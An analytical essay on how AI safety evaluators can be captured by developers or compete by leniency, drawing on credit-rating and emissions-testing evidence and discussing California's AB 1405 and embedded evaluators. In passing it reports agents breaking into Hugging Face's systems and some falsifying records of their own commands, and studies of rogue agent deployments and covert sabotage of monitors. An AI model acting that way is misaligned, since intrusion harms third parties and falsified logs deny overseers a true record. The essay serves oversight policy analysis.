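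The best-documented case began in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, study what the agents had done and why. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI chose the dates the researchers could investigate, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies.

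OpenAI first planned to give the researchers two days on its premises. It invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data, for six days in total, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. On that visit they also learned that PHASEONE, a word in the agents' messages that they had taken for a stage of some project, was an agent's name. It usually referred to an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others. If OpenAI had stopped at two days, an honest report might have missed one of the main organisers.

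The researchers took no fee, but they used an estimated $400,000 worth of free API credits, and OpenAI raised its usual limits on how fast they could run their analysis. Few nonprofits could have repeated the work without that help. This is strong evidence that the researchers depended on OpenAI, but there is no sign that they softened their verdict. OpenAI gave them more access than it had first offered, and the published findings were embarrassing, since about 700 agents had joined the attack and some had worked out how to falsify the record of their own commands.

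### Control over what evaluators publish

A developer that can't influence a finding may still be able to keep it private. METR described how this works in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones, but could not make them very hard to shut down.

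Earlier agreements had required METR to get companies' approval for certain reports. This time the companies had no right to approve the public report, but each could withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its information. Each could also redact or anonymise non-public facts about itself, and METR promised to mention a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

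METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced these terms and its later decisions. It offered companies the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it judged "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

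This goes further than Bauer-Kahan's second-hand remark, because an evaluator is describing an effect on its own published work, but it isn't evidence that METR changed a verdict. METR stands by its conclusions, and any careful evaluator would drop a claim it couldn't defend. The claims METR considered irrelevant are more of a concern, since an evaluator with no relationship to protect might have considered some of them relevant. The silent exit is a separate problem, because if the company with the worst findings withdraws, the rest of the report can be entirely accurate and still make the industry look safer than it is.

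The terms of the Hugging Face investigation were similar. OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms of the work. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They also edited the report for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Wijk and colleagues too stand by their conclusions, but they say they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgment calls as they drafted and edited.

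Developers have since promised evaluators more freedom. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI agreed days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, according to two people familiar with the negotiations. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions and decided what to publish. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information but did not seek approval of whole reports.

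Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by firms that are new to evaluating its models. It describes this as a precaution while these firms learn how the models work and establish a relationship with it. Newcomers, who have the least bargaining power, therefore also have the least freedom to publish, and each has a reason to make its first report favourable.

Some secrecy is reasonable. A full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help an attacker, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, accepts that evaluators should withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil a test. Trade secrets are a harder problem, because the facts a developer most wants to protect may be the ones that show how risky its model is. One solution is to let an outsider read the full text and report on the redactions.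 METR (2025) did this for an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. Such a review is useful even though METR also relies on Anthropic's goodwill.

### Staff who move between evaluators and developers

People move between AI developers and their evaluators, and the two sometimes share funders. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, used to work at OpenAI. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, led OpenAI's governance team. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, got its early funding partly from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had also made a grant to OpenAI. These links don't show that anyone has gone easy on a former employer or on another organisation backed by the same funder. Someone who has trained frontier models also knows better than most people where to look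 for problems. Future jobs are as much a concern as past ones, because an evaluator's staff may hope to work for a developer, which can pay far more than a nonprofit or a government.

Research has tested this worry in credit ratings, where analysts often leave rating agencies for firms they have rated. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) used other agencies' ratings as a benchmark to separate favouritism from real improvement in a firm's finances. If an analyst normally agrees with the benchmark but rates a firm one step higher shortly before joining it, the extra step suggests inflation. This difference-in-differences comparison measures the change in the gap between two sets of ratings rather than the size of the gap.

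They found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before changing jobs, but found no evidence that the same analysts inflated other firms' ratings. Market-based measures of the hiring firms' credit quality also indicated that the inflated ratings had become less informative. The AI cases lack this kind of evidence that verdicts were altered.

The prospect of a better job elsewhere can also make analysts work harder. Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, followed 245 analysts at Moody's and 24,406 of their ratings of securitised debt, issued between 2000 and 2009. She measured accuracy by how far a separate team at Moody's later corrected the ratings. Twenty-seven per cent of the analysts went on to join a prestigious investment bank that underwrote deals Moody's rated. An analyst whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average was 78 per cent, or 5.5 percentage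 points, more likely to get such a job.

The banks might have picked analysts who were already good. To test whether the prospect of a job changed how analysts worked, Kempf used sudden changes in the banks' demand for staff and, separately, the departures of colleagues who had started at Moody's in the same year but rated other kinds of securities. She estimates that a one-standard-deviation rise in the likelihood of being hired improved accuracy by 38 to 44 per cent. She concludes that restricting these moves without otherwise changing analysts' pay might make ratings worse.

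Kempf also found signs of favouritism. Analysts who gave optimistic ratings in general were no more likely to be hired, but those who were optimistic about a particular bank's deals were more likely to be hired by that bank. According to ProMarket, analysts' ratings of their future employers' securities became less accurate in their last year at Moody's. The two sets of findings are compatible if the wider job market rewards skill while a particular prospective employer rewards favours.

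AI evaluation looks more like the second situation. A Moody's analyst could impress one bank by rating another's deals well, but the best-paid jobs for an AI evaluator are at a handful of developers, and the evaluator may assess most of them. Accuracy is also harder for employers to observe, because a false approval of an AI model may never be discovered, whereas Moody's corrected its ratings as evidence of losses came in. Evaluators can still build a reputation by finding flaws that others missed, and developers have reasons to hire people with that skill. Nobody has done a comparable study of AI evaluators, so how much this offsets the temptation to please developers is unknown.

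### Selling tools to the developer

An evaluator that also sells advice or software to a developer has that business to protect, and it may end up judging its own product. Goodfire, a company that builds tools for examining the internal workings of AI models, is one of four organisations that OpenAI chose in November 2026 to assess its safety work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* includes OpenAI's description of the arrangement. Goodfire's researchers will use the company's platform to monitor training runs, debug models and improve their alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

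Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a firm that helps to fix a training run is badly placed to certify the result. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Although the refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, shareholders who know that a developer might pay billions for their company have a reason to stay on good terms with that developer, and a ban on consulting fees would not remove that reason.

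Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Faculty, is part of the consulting group Accenture. Anyone checking Faculty's independence would therefore have to look at what the whole group sells to Anthropic or buys from it.

### Independence rules and the researchers' letter

AB 1405, California's law on AI auditors, addresses several of these conflicts. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars an auditor from taking on a covered audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable payment for the audit does not by itself count as such a relationship. An auditor also may not evaluate a system or process that it materially designed or operated for the developer, which would matter to a firm in Goodfire's position. It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer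 with material responsibility for the subject of the audit, or took a material part in it.

The 12-month rule covers moves from developer to evaluator. For moves in the other direction, the law only forbids individuals to seek, negotiate or accept a job with the developer while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apply for one days after signing the report. An earlier version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarised, would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. Legislators dropped this bar, although it is the rule that research on ratings supports best. Cornaggia and colleagues found inflated ratings only for analysts' future employers, and Kempf suggests that a bar limited to firms an analyst has recently rated would reduce effort less than a general one. Such a bar might make it harder for evaluators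 to recruit in a field with so few employers, but waiting a year to join one company is a fairly small sacrifice.

Licensed accountants can meet AB 1405's independence requirements by following their own profession's rules. The law also covers only audits of controls that a developer needs to comply with state law, so it could exclude a voluntary investigation like the one at OpenAI.

The law doesn't entitle auditors to access. The clause about "other" relationships might cover an evaluator that a developer could deny access, and the state agency can add standards of independence. In their report to the developer, auditors must at least describe any material gaps in their information or access, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish the report. Evaluators that the state designates as IVOs will have to disclose more. According to Mondaq, their annual reports to the agency and the legislature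 must cover changes in governance and any funding sources relevant to their independence.

The researchers' letter of September 2026 addresses the problem of access more directly. Its signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, and a former OpenAI whistleblower, want evaluators to have the same access as a developer's own safety employees. They also want editorial control, disclosure of conflicts and protection from retaliation. Evaluators could cite the equal-access standard when requesting documents, so a developer could no longer present each extra one as a favour. Outsiders could also see when a developer had refused evaluators something its own staff could open.

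The letter also asks for several evaluation groups to be admitted. This would help most if the groups examined the same thing, because an evaluator that softened a finding would risk a rival publishing it. Siegel Singh, who wants evaluators to be paid from a shared pot, similarly suggested to Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work. Evaluators who all want to be invited back might still soften their findings in the same way, so at least one should have a right of entry that the developer can't withdraw.

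A legal right of entry also has a drawback. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the station that companies tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. OpenAI's second and third invitations to METR suggest that voluntary relationships do produce candour. A law could set a minimum level of access and leave developers free to offer more.

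### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for a time and use its internal systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of "employee-like access". Reuters reported in October that Anthropic was still settling what Faculty could see and how it would report. OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November.

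| Assessor | Subject | Extent | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | OpenAI approves the staff it may interview and can withhold information on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | One training run at first | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
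| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models and documents; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These terms give assessors much less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which will deter anybody who wants to report a problem quietly. *OpenAI's "independent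 assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, contrasts the terms with a standard METR proposed in October, under which evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It says assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it has a process for giving assessors statements about what they learn informally.

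Even on these terms, embedded evaluators depend less on what a developer says about itself. Apollo will work from training data, internal test results and monitoring records. There is also some evidence that embedded evaluators find problems. METR lists a March 2026 project, proposed by an Anthropic employee, in which a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

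The developer still decides what evaluators may examine. Mowshowitz notes that none of OpenAI's four assessments will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessments also cover different subjects, so they provide little of the mutual checking that the letter's signatories hoped for.

Apollo's publication terms are better than a general right to redact. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can say so. Readers of the final report should therefore be able to tell roughly how much is missing.

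Embedding evaluators in a developer's offices for months probably deepens personal ties. They will come to like some of the people there and rely on them to explain the systems. In bond ratings, longer relationships between raters and issuers were associated with better ratings but not with fewer defaults. Embedded evaluators are still employed by a separate organisation, unlike the Boeing employees who certified parts of the company's own aircraft for the US regulator.

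The ties can also help an evaluator, and a developer can cut them. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI later fired him and two other safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. All three now criticise the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise, though they have their own dispute with the company. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they give OpenAI's remaining staff reason to be more guarded with the assessors.

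Some of the precautions that developers have discussed would make the balance worse. According to one of Reuters' sources, they included having laboratory employees watch embedded teams at work and stopping evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both would protect trade secrets, but the first would discourage frank interviews, and the second would leave an evaluator reliant on one developer, with no other to compare it with. A better way to limit personal ties would be to replace the individual evaluators regularly but keep the same organisation, so that it retains what it has learned about the developer's systems. However, OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team, so it would also have a say over the replacements.

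## Evaluators competing by being lenient

Competition for clients can produce false approvals even when no developer captures an evaluator. In a race to the bottom, evaluators lower their standards to keep clients. Developers can also shop for an evaluator, trying several until one approves. This can succeed even if every evaluator keeps its standards, because good evaluators also make mistakes. Both problems depend on the developer's freedom to choose, but they need different remedies. If government held every evaluator to the same strict standard, the race to the bottom would end, but developers could still shop.

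### What another attempt is worth

Suppose that five evaluators each wrongly approve an unsafe model 10 per cent of the time, and that their errors are independent. A developer that hires one of them has a 10 per cent chance of getting an unsafe model approved. If it can try all five and disclose only an approval, it fails only if all five refuse, which has a probability of 0.9 to the power of 5, or about 59 per cent. The developer therefore has about a 41 per cent chance of success, even though no evaluator has been lenient or dishonest.

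Shopping around also makes every approval less informative. Suppose half of the models developers submit are unsafe, and each evaluator approves 90 per cent of safe models and 10 per cent of unsafe ones. If each developer can try only one evaluator, 10 per cent of approved models are unsafe. If each can try up to five, and the evaluators' errors are independent, the share rises to 29 per cent.

Real evaluators' errors are probably correlated. If they all use the same public test questions, an unsafe model that passes one will pass the rest, and a developer gains nothing by trying again. If the five always reach the same verdict on half of unsafe models and judge the other half independently, the shopper's chance of success falls from 41 to 25 per cent. But evaluators that make the same mistakes cannot catch one another's errors, so government should not want them all to be alike. Hadfield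 and Clark hope that competition will produce a variety of methods, but that variety also makes shopping more likely to succeed if developers can hide refusals.

A duty to disclose every engagement would make better use of the variety among evaluators. If the government saw all five verdicts and required at least three approvals, an unsafe model would pass less than 1 per cent of the time with independent errors, and about 5 per cent of the time in the half-and-half case.

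| How a developer with an unsafe model gets approval | Independent errors | Same verdict on half of unsafe models |
|---|---|---|
| Hires one evaluator | 10% | 10% |
| Tries up to five and discloses only an approval | 41% | 25% |
| Hires five, discloses every verdict and needs three approvals | 0.9% | 5% |

Few developers would want to pay for five evaluations, but disclosing refusals helps even without a voting rule. If a developer collects four refusals before its first approval, a government that knows about the refusals can ask what changed. If errors are independent and occur at the rates above, four refusals followed by an approval are 729 times as likely for an unsafe model as for a safe one.

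The duty to report would have to begin before a contract is signed. A developer can ask several evaluators at a first meeting how they would judge its safeguards, or end an evaluation when the early results look bad. Evaluators themselves should therefore report preliminary tests and abandoned engagements to government. The record should also show which version of the model each evaluator tested, because a developer that has fixed a fault has a good reason to seek another evaluation.

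Charging developers for each evaluation would help less. In 2008 the rating agencies agreed to charge upfront fees, which make issuers pay for unfavourable ratings as well as favourable ones. But five evaluation fees would hardly deter a developer that spends billions of dollars on computing. Delay might deter it more, though it can avoid much of the delay by hiring all five evaluators at once.

### Why complicated products invite shopping

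Economists worked out much of the theory of shopping for credit ratings. In a simple version, each agency's rating equals the bond's true quality plus an honest error that averages zero. If an issuer obtains several ratings and publishes only the highest, then:

expected published rating = true quality + (typical size of error × m)

Here the typical size of error is its standard deviation, and m depends on the number of agencies. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, m is 0 for one agency, 0.56 for two, 0.85 for three and 1.16 for five. Published ratings therefore rise with the number of agencies and with the size of their errors, even though each agency is right on average. When a bond is so simple that every agency gives it the same rating, the issuer gains nothing by shopping around.

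*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) summarises a 2009 model by Skreta and Veldkamp in which more complex securities lead to more shopping for ratings and to a systematic bias in the ratings that issuers disclose. In another 2009 model, by Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, agencies can inflate ratings on purpose, and they do so more when more investors take ratings at face value. In both models, extra competition makes the problem worse.

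An AI evaluation is complex in this sense when its result depends on the testers' skill. Some users will also take the verdict at face value. A business customer, or an official completing a form, may check only that an approval exists.

Competition can also give an evaluator less reason to protect its reputation, because rivals reduce the future profits that a good reputation brings. For the invented evaluator discussed earlier, which loses $20 million if someone discovers a false approval, honesty is more profitable once the chance of discovery exceeds 25 per cent. If new rivals halve that loss to $10 million, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. Becker and Milbourn also cite a model by Hörner (2002) in which competition makes reputation matter more, because customers can punish a bad firm only if they have somewhere else to go. That threat encourages restaurants to maintain quality, but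 a developer may leave an evaluator because its work is too thorough.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating began as a service that investors paid for. John Moody introduced his scale in 1909 to rate railway bonds. Clark and Hadfield recount that governments began using ratings to regulate financial institutions in the 1930s, for example by forbidding banks to buy bonds rated below BBB. In 1973 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tied brokers' capital requirements to ratings from a short list of approved agencies, and insurance and pension regulators later adopted similar rules.

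By then issuers were starting to pay for ratings themselves. They were partly buying what the law professor Frank Partnoy calls a "regulatory license", because without the right rating they couldn't sell their debt to banks, mutual funds or pension funds. So a rating could be worth buying even if nobody trusted it.

Signs of trouble appeared well before the crisis. Standard and Poor's (S&P) and Moody's gave a bond issue by Orange County, California, their highest rating a few months before the county filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Enron kept high ratings until shortly before it went bankrupt in 2001.

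Companies still had little chance to shop for ratings of ordinary corporate bonds. S&P and Moody's rated almost all of those sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer paid, and could do so from published accounts. But the agencies lacked the public data to rate securities built from bundles of mortgages on their own, so an issuer could avoid an unwelcome rating by withholding information.

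Moody's revenue also grew quickly, from $457 million in 1997 to almost $2.3 billion in 2007, and Becker and Milbourn think the gains in profit were concentrated in these complex securities. They add that a temporary boom can strengthen the incentive to cheat, because current profits are large compared with the future profits that a good reputation would protect.

When borrowers began to default on their mortgages, the rating agencies very quickly cut whole classes of mortgage-backed securities from AAA to junk. Ratings shopping and deliberate leniency probably contributed to the original ratings, and so did honest mistakes about house prices, but nobody can say precisely how much each mattered. The agencies also had little to fear from lawsuits or the SEC.

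*Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014) reports that Raymond McDaniel, then chief executive of Moody's, suggested in a 2007 memorandum that competition might penalise quality instead of promoting it. The same essay observes that ratings quality has "surprisingly few friends", since issuers want high ratings and investors don't want downgrades. McDaniel had an interest in facing fewer competitors, so his opinion needs support from other sources.

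Before an AI model is released, an evaluator can't test it unless the developer agrees, which makes it more like a mortgage security than a corporate bond. After release, evaluators can test the public version without the developer's permission. If they routinely did so and published the results, the developer would find it harder to hide an unfavourable evaluation, though by then people would already be using the model.

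### Fitch's growth and the older agencies

Becker and Milbourn studied how S&P's and Moody's corporate bond ratings changed as a third agency, Fitch, grew. S&P and Moody's rated nearly every corporate bond anyway, so they could look for a race to the bottom in a market where issuers did little shopping for ratings. Fitch was founded in 1913 but stayed small until new managers recapitalised it in 1989. Its share of bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

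Fitch's growth was also uneven across industries. Its average share of ratings in real estate rose from 17 per cent in 1995–2000 to 42 per cent in 2001–2006, but in air, water and road transport it rose only from 12 to 15 per cent. Becker and Milbourn used these differences to separate the effect of competition from general trends in the bond market. They controlled for lasting differences between industries and for changes from year to year.

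When Fitch's market share was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), firms' ratings rose by the equivalent of one firm in five moving up a step, for example from A− to A. When Becker and Milbourn controlled for each firm's identity and accounts, the estimate fell to one firm in nine and became less certain statistically. For individual bonds, the estimate was about one in 17. The effect was larger for firms with more debt, which have more to gain from a good rating.

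The ratings also became worse at separating weak firms from strong ones, which a general rise in ratings need not cause. The relationship between ratings and bond yields was a third weaker in industries at the 75th percentile of Fitch's market share than in those at the 25th. In one comparison, firms that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated investment grade when competition was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when competition was high.

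Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition most likely weakened the older agencies' reason to protect their reputations. But Fitch did not choose its industries at random, so something else might have attracted Fitch and also raised ratings. They found no sign that Fitch grew faster where profits or demand for debt were rising. Accounting ratios predicted default as well in Fitch's industries as elsewhere, so default was not simply harder to predict there. Firms did tend to go to Fitch when the older agencies had rated their bonds low, but this would have made competition's effect look smaller than it was.

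Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the question in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* After controlling for industry effects that researchers can't observe directly, they found no relationship between Fitch's share and the level of ratings, and they conclude that competition did not inflate ratings. This seriously challenges the first of Becker and Milbourn's findings, but it doesn't by itself explain why the ratings also became worse at predicting default.

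The evidence from ratings of government debt is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. DBRS itself seems to have been fairly lenient. The study also found that pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

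Clark and Hadfield drew almost the opposite lesson from the rating agencies. They complained that S&P and Moody's dominated the market, and wanted government to protect competition among AI evaluators, by limiting market share if necessary. If Becker and Milbourn are right, breaking up a dominant pair of evaluators could make verdicts worse unless something else stops evaluators from competing by being lenient. Clark and Hadfield accept much of this, warning that without strong oversight, evaluators may compete only by lowering their standards. They cite research by Baghai and Becker (2019), which found that after errors forced S&P to withdraw some ratings and damaged its reputation, it recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

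### Emissions tests in New York

Vehicle testing is closer to a licensed market for AI evaluation, because the state licenses the testers and sets the standard for passing. According to a survey in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts* (Pierce and Snyder), 27 US states, including New York, rely on competing private testers, while 11 run their own stations.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce et al., 2013) analysed all 28 million computer-based tests of petrol cars and light vehicles at 11,423 New York stations between 2007 and 2010. In these tests, an inspector connects equipment to the car's onboard computer, which records faults that might raise emissions. They are harder to cheat on than the older tests of exhaust gas, but a mechanic can erase the stored faults just before the test or substitute data from a cleaner car of the same model.

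The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, but stations could earn far more from repairs and servicing. Bennett and colleagues give the example of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, which needed an estimated $2,200 of such work a year. They also found that failing a car made its owner 11 per cent less likely to return the following year.

Stations with more rivals nearby passed more cars. Each extra station within 0.2 miles, roughly two city blocks, raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or about 0.09 points after controls for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Since 93 per cent of cars passed, the smaller figure means that one more competitor led stations to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. Each further competitor had a smaller effect, but the effect remained positive up to the sixth.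 Competition mainly reduced the number of strict stations, and new stations were the most lenient.

The evidence fits the explanation that stations in dense areas were lenient because they feared losing customers better than it fits the explanation that they learned tricks from one another. To test this, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 stations that inspected only their own organisations' vehicles, such as those of city governments, universities and utilities. These stations had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. Among stations open to the public, competition had its largest effect on cars whose tests were easiest to manipulate. It had little effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.

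Each competitor has a modest effect, and much of the cheating in emissions testing may have little to do with the number of nearby rivals. Earlier studies of exhaust tests in California, Mexico and New York estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed 20 to 50 per cent of cars that should have failed. Tightening the rules may not help much if inspectors can adjust the results. Pierce and Snyder found that when the state tightened its emissions standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

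New York's fixed prices raise a problem for the fixed fees that some people propose for AI evaluators. Stations could not offer discounts, so they had to attract customers in other ways, and customers cared most about the test result. If evaluators can compete on price, some may do that instead of being lenient, but the New York data can't show how many would, because the state didn't allow price competition.

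### Where competition has helped

Competition has improved some markets for expert judgement. A.M. Best was the only agency rating insurance companies until S&P entered the market. Becker and Milbourn cite a 2008 study by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, which found that S&P's entry improved the content of insurers' ratings. The result depends on a particular model of what the ratings should have been, but the Fitch studies also depend on assumptions about what makes a good rating.

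Hong and Kacperczyk (2010) found that competition had good effects among equity analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy. Institutional investors pay for this advice indirectly, so the companies that analysts write about have no fees to take elsewhere. Analysts also make short-term predictions, which soon prove right or wrong, whereas many corporate bonds are first rated ten or twenty years before they mature.

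Even in corporate bonds, some evidence favours the agencies. Covitz and Harrison (2003) studied Moody's and S&P in 1997–2002 and found that concern for reputation outweighed the agencies' conflicts of interest. That period overlaps with the early part of Becker and Milbourn's study, when Fitch was only beginning to gain market share, so both findings may be right. Moderate competition might leave agencies enough future profit to make honesty worthwhile.

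AI evaluators are more like bond-rating agencies than equity analysts, because developers usually pay them and a wrong verdict on bioweapon risk may stay hidden for years. Mistakes about some other risks are discovered sooner. If an evaluator reports that a model's safeguards resist known attacks, and hobbyists get past them with a known attack in the week of release, everyone can see that the evaluator was wrong. Competition is therefore more likely to reward accuracy when the public can check an evaluation soon after release, provided that government or customers stop hiring inaccurate evaluators or stop accepting their verdicts.

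### What licences and rivals can prevent

Hadfield and Clark respond to the danger of leniency by arguing that licensing stops evaluators from competing on quality. But the New York stations were licensed and audited, and competition among them was still associated with leniency. The state audited every station at least once in 2010, carrying out almost 7,000 open and undercover audits in total. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

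Those penalties affected about 1.5 per cent of the stations in the study. Even if only one station in ten had cheated, and every penalty had fallen on a cheat, a cheat would have had about a 15 per cent chance of losing its licence, at least temporarily, that year. That might deter some owners, but it would not have deterred the hypothetical evaluator, whose break-even chance was 25 per cent.

A licence can work as Hadfield and Clark intend only if government can measure quality and detect lenient verdicts, and if losing the licence costs an evaluator more than leniency earns it. Evaluators must also believe that government would revoke a licence, which Hadfield and Clark say requires a competitive market with enough business for several evaluators. Because a licence sets a minimum standard, competition may push the strictest evaluators down towards it even when nobody breaks the rules.

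Hadfield and Clark's model also requires that developers can switch evaluators fairly easily, so an evaluator that refuses to pass a model can lose business. A government could reduce this problem by limiting when developers may switch. For instance, developers could change evaluators freely between models, but after a refusal they would have to satisfy the same evaluator or appeal to government before hiring another. The evaluator could still lose the next contract, but the developer couldn't get around the refusal by hiring a rival. Appeals would need to be quick, because an incompetent evaluator could otherwise hold up a safe model for months.

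Such a rule would also deal with shopping, which licences don't prevent. All five evaluators in the example could meet a licence standard that allows a 10 per cent error rate, and a developer could still get an unsafe model approved 41 per cent of the time.

Hadfield and Clark's other safeguard is that rival evaluators will expose one another's cheating. A rival can do this only if it sees enough of the model and the evaluation to recognise that the verdict was wrong, and before release it usually can't. Bond-rating agencies could see one another's ratings of the same bonds, but Becker and Milbourn suggest that such comparisons may make agencies reluctant to deviate too far from each other.

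A rival also needs a reason to expose a lenient evaluator. Doing so takes time and may bring a lawsuit, while all honest evaluators share the benefit. Developers may then avoid the evaluator that complained, because it has shown that it is strict and willing to cause trouble. Being equally lenient is easier, and many New York stations seem to have done that. If there are only a few evaluators, they may also keep quiet about each other in the hope that the others will do the same for them.

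Government could discourage leniency by rewarding evaluators that prove errors in their rivals' work and letting them repeat a sample of each other's tests. An evaluator that found a false approval might receive part of the fine, or the right to evaluate that developer's next model. Rivals would then have a reason to look for mistakes even if developers disliked it. They would also have a reason to exaggerate small disagreements, so a neutral party would have to judge their claims.

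### Competition among governments

Developers can also look for a lenient government. In Hadfield and Clark's example of seven facial recognition evaluators, Country B refuses to license the evaluator that uses human panels. A developer that prefers this evaluator can stay out of Country B, pay for a second evaluator there, or lobby its government to accept the first.

The developer's decision will depend largely on the size of the market. Suppose that a second evaluation and the changes it requires would cost $5 million a year. If the developer expects to earn $50 million a year in Country B, it will probably pay, and Country B keeps its standard. If the developer expects to earn only $3 million, it would rather leave, and Country B has to lower its standard or lose the product.

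Giving way can be reasonable. Hadfield and Clark point out that Country B would keep its legal right to change its mind, and that results from the other countries might show that the panels do meet its goals. A poorer country may also save money by relying on richer countries' supervision. But if Country B gives way only because the developer threatens to leave, and other small countries then do the same, standards will fall without anyone learning whether the evaluator is any good.

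A large market can raise standards when developers need a locally licensed evaluator's approval to sell there, and when making one version of a product is cheaper than making several. Frontier models fit this fairly well. They are expensive to train, so a developer would rather build one that satisfies the strictest important market than train another for everyone else. The effect is weaker for safeguards that a developer can add or remove by country, such as a filter on users' requests.

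Standards are more likely to fall when a developer needs only one approval and can get it anywhere. If countries automatically accept each other's licences, a developer can enter every market with a licence from the most lenient country. Rules that depend on where a developer is based are also easy to escape if it can move. Bennett and colleagues give a similar example from New York, where the owner of a car that can't pass an emissions test may sell it in a region with looser rules. Bioweapon risk adds another difficulty, because a country can gain jobs and taxes from a lenient regime while most of the potential victims live abroad.

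Countries can share evaluations without accepting the lowest standard. Clark and Hadfield describe a scheme for medical devices in which a private auditor examines a manufacturer once, and Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept the resulting report. The audit covers the requirements of every country where the manufacturer wants to sell, so the loosest rules don't decide the result. The scheme also sends observers to watch auditors at work. It became fully operational in 2017, and participation grew from 222 manufacturers in January of that year to 2,711 in August 2018.

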